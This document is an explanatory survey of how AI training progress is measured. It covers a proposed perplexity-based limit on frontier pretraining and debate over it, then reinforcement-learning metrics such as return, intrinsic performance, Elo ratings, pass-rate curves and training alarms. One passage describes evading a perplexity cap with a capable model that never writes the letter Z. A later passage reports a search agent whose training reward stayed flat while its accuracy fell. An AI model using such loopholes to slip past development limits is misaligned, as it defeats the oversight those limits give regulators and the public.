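In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal's central passage. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had reached specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

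The case for using pretraining loss is reasonable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that improvements in it have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on the company's behalf. The reply includes Anthropic's loss curve and calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But reinforcement learning does not affect pretraining loss, so a limit based on pretraining loss would miss much of what makes current models capable.

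The table gives the loss of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability, as reported in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, and Lorica attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scored below o1 and o3. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o, which also lacked the reinforcement learning for long reasoning that produced o1 and o3. This suggests that loss can still help to rank models with similar later training, although four models are too few to prove it.

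The importance of pretraining also changes over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the progress came from training after pretraining. Since GPT-5.3, the loss has been falling quickly again. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed most of the earlier progress but been more useful in 2026.

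Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the limit as part of a larger set of rules, because it would slow development somewhat and could be amended.

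Larsen and colleagues also describe an easy way to cheat a perplexity limit. A company could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so any such limit would permit it. As in the coin example, one missing outcome makes the loss infinite but hardly affects what the model can do. Auditors would notice a missing letter, but Larsen and colleagues expect that subtler versions exist.

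Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their losses, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 900 nats on a passage. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.90 nats per token. If the other's splits it into 1,300, its loss is 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window, although both models predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues believe that an independent organisation could fairly easily create a shared test set for all the companies.

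## Measuring progress by return and by smoother substitutes

Every training step already computes a loss, so plotting it takes no extra work. Measuring return takes extra rollouts, and the result is noisy. Return can also rise in uneven jumps, which makes it hard to forecast. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that are as smooth as a loss but still depend on how well the policy performs.

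### How many rollouts a comparison needs

Suppose one policy succeeds 50% of the time and another 55%. Verma uses a standard formula for the number of samples that each side of a comparison needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ²/Δ²

Here Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of a single result. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a success rate near 50%, σ is 0.5, so detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 1,570 rollouts per policy. If each rollout takes a minute, one robot would need about 52 hours to compare the two policies. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many rollouts.

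Testing both policies on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, because each task's difficulty affects both policies. If their results differ on only a quarter of the tasks, about 780 tasks are enough.

Comparing two training methods takes more computation, because the same method produces a different policy with each random seed. If the final success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the formula gives 16 complete training runs per method to detect a gain of 5 percentage points, and about 99 to detect a gain of 2 points.

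Small tests are especially risky when developers use them to choose a checkpoint. One of Verma's search agents scored 66.7% on a trivia dataset in a test with about 36 questions, but 55.6% in a later test with 500. The margin of error with 36 questions is about 16 points either way, so the checkpoint with the highest score may have got it by chance.

### A lower loss without better results

Given these drawbacks, a loss that ranked policies correctly would be useful. Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models*, hoped to use one to fit scaling laws, formulas that predict how performance or the best model size changes with training compute. They trained networks of five sizes, from 32 million to 988 million parameters, on recorded episodes from 132 control and robotics tasks.

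One method trained the policy only to imitate the recorded actions. The other put 75% of the weight in its policy loss on imitation and the rest on actions that a learned value function rated highly. The imitation method's final training loss was about 0.1 lower. The researchers then tested the largest model from each method on 73 simulated tasks, with 100 trials per task. The table gives success rates, except in the first row, which gives reward as a share of an expert's.

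| Tasks | Imitation (lower loss) | Partly reinforcement learning (higher loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 control tasks | 89.2% | 93.2% |
| 7 tower-building tasks | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| 30 pyramid-building tasks | 50.5% | 55.6% |
| 3 insertion tasks | 82.0% | 83.7% |
| 1 stacking task | 12.0% | 40.0% |

The method with the lower loss did not perform better in any group. The differences are clear only for pyramids and stacking, because the confidence intervals overlap in the other three rows. Only 28% of the recorded episodes in the stacking data succeeded, so a policy could imitate them accurately and still fail most of the time.

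The two losses contain different terms, so a gap of 0.1 between them has no clear meaning. A lower loss could still go with better performance within one method, but the comparison led Springenberg and colleagues to fit their scaling laws to return. For each training run, they tested six checkpoints with 100 trials on each of 102 simulated tasks, a total of 61,200 episodes, and drew an S-shaped curve through the six averages. For a single pass over the data, the best model size under the fitted laws was 1.33 billion parameters for imitation and 954 million for the other method.

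### Measuring skill in units of compute

Averaging over 102 tasks helps smooth the return, but someone studying a single game can't do this. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game in which the agent earns 1 for each enemy it destroys and 10 for finishing the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to reach an average return of 5 or 10, but not much more to reach 15 or 20. A steep rise in return may therefore reflect the scoring rules more than faster learning.

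"Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning" uses intrinsic performance as a substitute for return. A policy's intrinsic performance is the least compute that any model in a family needs to reach the same return, regardless of how much compute was used to train the policy itself. The models in the family differ in size but are all trained in the same way.

For example, suppose a run needs at least 1 unit of compute to reach a return of 5, 4 units to reach 10 and 5 units to reach 20. Going from 5 to 10 then multiplies intrinsic performance by four, but going from 10 to 20 raises it by only 25%. The new scale changes the spacing between returns but ranks policies in the same order.

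On this scale the learning curves became regular. After an early phase of training, they approximately followed

I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b

where I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of environment steps, and the other symbols are positive constants. The first term is large when the model is too small, and the second when it has too little experience. The formula implies that the best model size grows as a power of the compute budget. Hilton and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 0.40 to 0.65 for StarPilot and two similar games, and 0.76 for a one-against-one version of Dota 2. With an exponent of 0.5, a budget 100 times larger calls for a model 10 times larger. They consider their exponents uncertain, partly because they did not tune a separate learning-rate schedule for every budget.

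Intrinsic performance can help researchers divide a compute budget between model size and experience, but it can't predict the return from a larger budget. By definition, the most efficient run with ten times the compute has ten times the intrinsic performance. Researchers have to carry out that run to learn what return this corresponds to.

### Rating agents through simulated matches

To make that prediction, Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents with A2C, a simple actor-critic method, on StarPilot and on Craftax, a game of exploration, combat and survival. They gave each agent an Elo rating, as used in chess, to get a smoother measure than average return.

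Both games have a single player, so the matches were simulated. The researchers reserved 1,024 versions of each game for evaluation and ran every agent on them. Each match compared two agents on the same version. The agent with the higher return won, and a tie counted as half a win for each. The researchers then fitted ratings to the results with the Bradley–Terry formula and set a random policy's rating to zero. An agent rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their matches.

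The study had two stages. The first searched over learning rates and batch sizes at small compute budgets and fitted power laws to the best settings. Laws fitted on budgets up to 10¹⁶ operations gave settings for 10¹⁷ that were nearly as good as the best found, with an average return of 32.0 against 32.3 on StarPilot and 63.5 against 64.8 on Craftax. The second stage trained models of several sizes at each budget, with ten runs per size, to estimate the best size and its rating.

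Between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations, the best rating rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ten times the compute added 241 points on StarPilot and 224 on Craftax, so the agent with more compute should beat the other in about four matches out of five. The table shows how well these trends predicted ratings when the researchers extended them. The last column shows how far from 50% an agent with the predicted rating would score against the actual agent.

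| Game and compute | Predicted rating | Actual rating | Error in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot, 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 1,111 | +5.8 points |
| Craftax, 10¹⁸ | 2,043 | 2,088 | −6.4 points |
| StarPilot, 10¹⁹ | 1,393 | 1,312 | +11.3 points |
| Craftax, 10¹⁹ | 2,267 | 2,186 | +11.4 points |

These are good predictions for budgets 10 and 100 times larger than any used in the fit. But both predictions at 10¹⁹ were too high, which may mean that progress slows at larger budgets. The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result, although it trained on 135 billion frames instead of 4 billion.

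Average return was much harder to predict. On StarPilot, a straight line fitted the small runs well but extrapolated worse than the line for Elo. On Craftax, the line didn't fit even the small runs, and its error at 10¹⁸ was very large.

Elo is smoother, but it counts a narrow win as much as a wide one. Suppose agent A scores 10 on every version of a game, while agent B scores 11 on 60% of them and 0 on the rest. B wins 60% of the matches and gets the higher rating, but its average return is only 6.6. Elo can therefore rank agents in the opposite order from their returns, which intrinsic performance never does. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rating is relative to the other agents in the league and may be less informative when the size of the reward matters. They also tested only one algorithm.

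### Agents that dropped a skill

Despite the smooth trend on Craftax, the ranking of a larger and a smaller model changed at smaller budgets. The larger model did better at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. The researchers excluded the 10¹⁴ results when they fitted their Craftax laws.

They traced the reversal to the rules of the game. On most levels the agent must defeat at least eight enemies to open the door to the next level. On the first level the door to the dungeon is always open, but it is hard to reach because it lies inside a mountain. Up to 10¹⁴ operations, agents of both sizes improved mainly by fighting and hardly ever entered the dungeon. At 3 × 10¹⁴, they had learned to enter it, which earns more, and had stopped fighting on the way.

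Zheng and colleagues suggest that an agent that swaps one skill for another doesn't need a bigger network, which gives the smaller model an advantage because it can train on more frames with the same compute. This is a conjecture, but the agents' success rates at fighting and at entering the dungeon support it. The researchers connect the pattern to ray interference, in which learning one skill suppresses another, and doubt that one scaling law can cover every environment. They found the lost skill only by counting each achievement separately, since neither return nor Elo would have shown it.

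### Compute curves for language models

Language models trained on problems with checkable answers have a more convenient measure, the pass rate, which is the share of answers that are correct. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how it grows. They held 1,000 mathematics problems out of training and generated 16 answers to each after every 100 training steps. They then fitted the curve

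R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

where R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the pass rate levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%. In three repeated runs of a smaller experiment, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points, so they treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

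The curve describes a method's speed and its final result separately. Suppose two methods start at 20% with B equal to 2. One has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from 20% to that ceiling after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 60% and needs 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 2,000 GPU-hours the first method leads by 44% to 28%, but after 20,000 the second leads by 58% to 50%. In practice, Khatri and colleagues found that small batches and short answers looked better early in training, but larger batches and longer answers eventually overtook them.

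The forecasts work only for stable methods. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so a curve fitted to its early progress would have misled. The fits also usually exclude the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress follows a different pattern.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such curves also predict results on other kinds of tasks. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and another on mathematics and coding. They fitted the first 200 steps with an S-shaped curve and with a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

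Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well because an S-shaped curve can be very close to a straight line over a short range of compute. For example, a curve that starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and a B of 1, and reaches 40% after 1 unit of compute gives 33.3%, 40% and 46.7% at 0.5, 1 and 2 units. These points fit exactly on a line that rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute. At 4 units the curve gives 52.0% and the line 53.3%, a smaller gap than the 2-point margin above. At 16 units they give 57.6% and 66.7%, so the choice of formula matters a great deal for long forecasts.

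The longer runs also did not settle which formula to use. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but much less so for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model of training, that both formulas are good approximations over a limited range of compute. This result supports modest extrapolation but gives no reason to trust a predicted ceiling far beyond the data.

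Pass rate can also rise while coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in many tries, shrinks. On several mathematics benchmarks, the trained model was correct more often than the base model on one try but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 tries at each.

### Training quantities that work as alarms

Full evaluations take too much compute to run after every update, so developers also watch quantities that training already produces. These are poor measures of progress, but developers can use them to spot a broken run early.

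| Quantity | Warning sign | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the old policy | Sudden jump | The update went too far for the old batch to be a good guide |
| Entropy | Rapid fall or sharp rise | The policy is losing alternatives, or its choices are becoming random |
| Clipping rate | Large share of samples outside the clip range | Many samples no longer contribute a gradient, and the policy may be moving too fast |
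| Value loss | Growth without limit | The value estimates are diverging, often because the update steps are too large |

Each warning sign can have a harmless cause. Entropy also falls in successful training, and the value loss can jump when an agent finds its first reward. Reassuring values are weak evidence that training is working. The clipping rate is always zero on the first update from a fresh batch if the training and generation software compute the same probabilities, because every probability ratio is then 1. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats shows that the policy changed only a little, but the change could have made it better or worse.

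In Verma's experience, entropy changes first, KL divergence and clipping follow, and reward and evaluation scores change last. Verma estimates that the training curves lagged behind the model's real ability by about 50 to 100 steps, so he advises against stopping a run after only ten steps of flat reward. These figures come from one practitioner's runs, and the lag may differ elsewhere.

Some warning signs are specific to language models. One is the share of answers that the program cuts off for length, which had risen above 10% in the unstable recipe that Khatri and colleagues started from. Another is the share of prompts whose answers all get the same score.

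### Why the true task still needs its own test

All of these alarms can fail to trigger while a policy learns the wrong thing. One of Verma's search agents kept a training reward of about 0.50 while the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The reward included more than correctness, so only a separate test of the answers could reveal the decline.

Held-out problems from the training collection are a better check, but they can miss failures too. When Khatri and colleagues trained with small batches, the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising after scores on separate benchmarks had stopped improving. Cheng and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model the same mathematics training. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

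Robotics has had the same problem for years, because return measured in a simulator can be accurate for the simulated robot but not for the one people will use. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) compared popular algorithms under conditions that differed from training, such as noisy sensors or a robot with a different mass. The algorithm with the highest training return was the wrong choice for the new conditions.

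The test must also match how people will use the policy. Verma describes a 14-billion-parameter model that, after training, beat its original version by 16.7 points when both always chose the most likely next token. When both could reason at length before answering, the trained model lost by 23.6 points. Verma therefore runs both models through the same script, with the same prompts, settings and rules for extracting answers.
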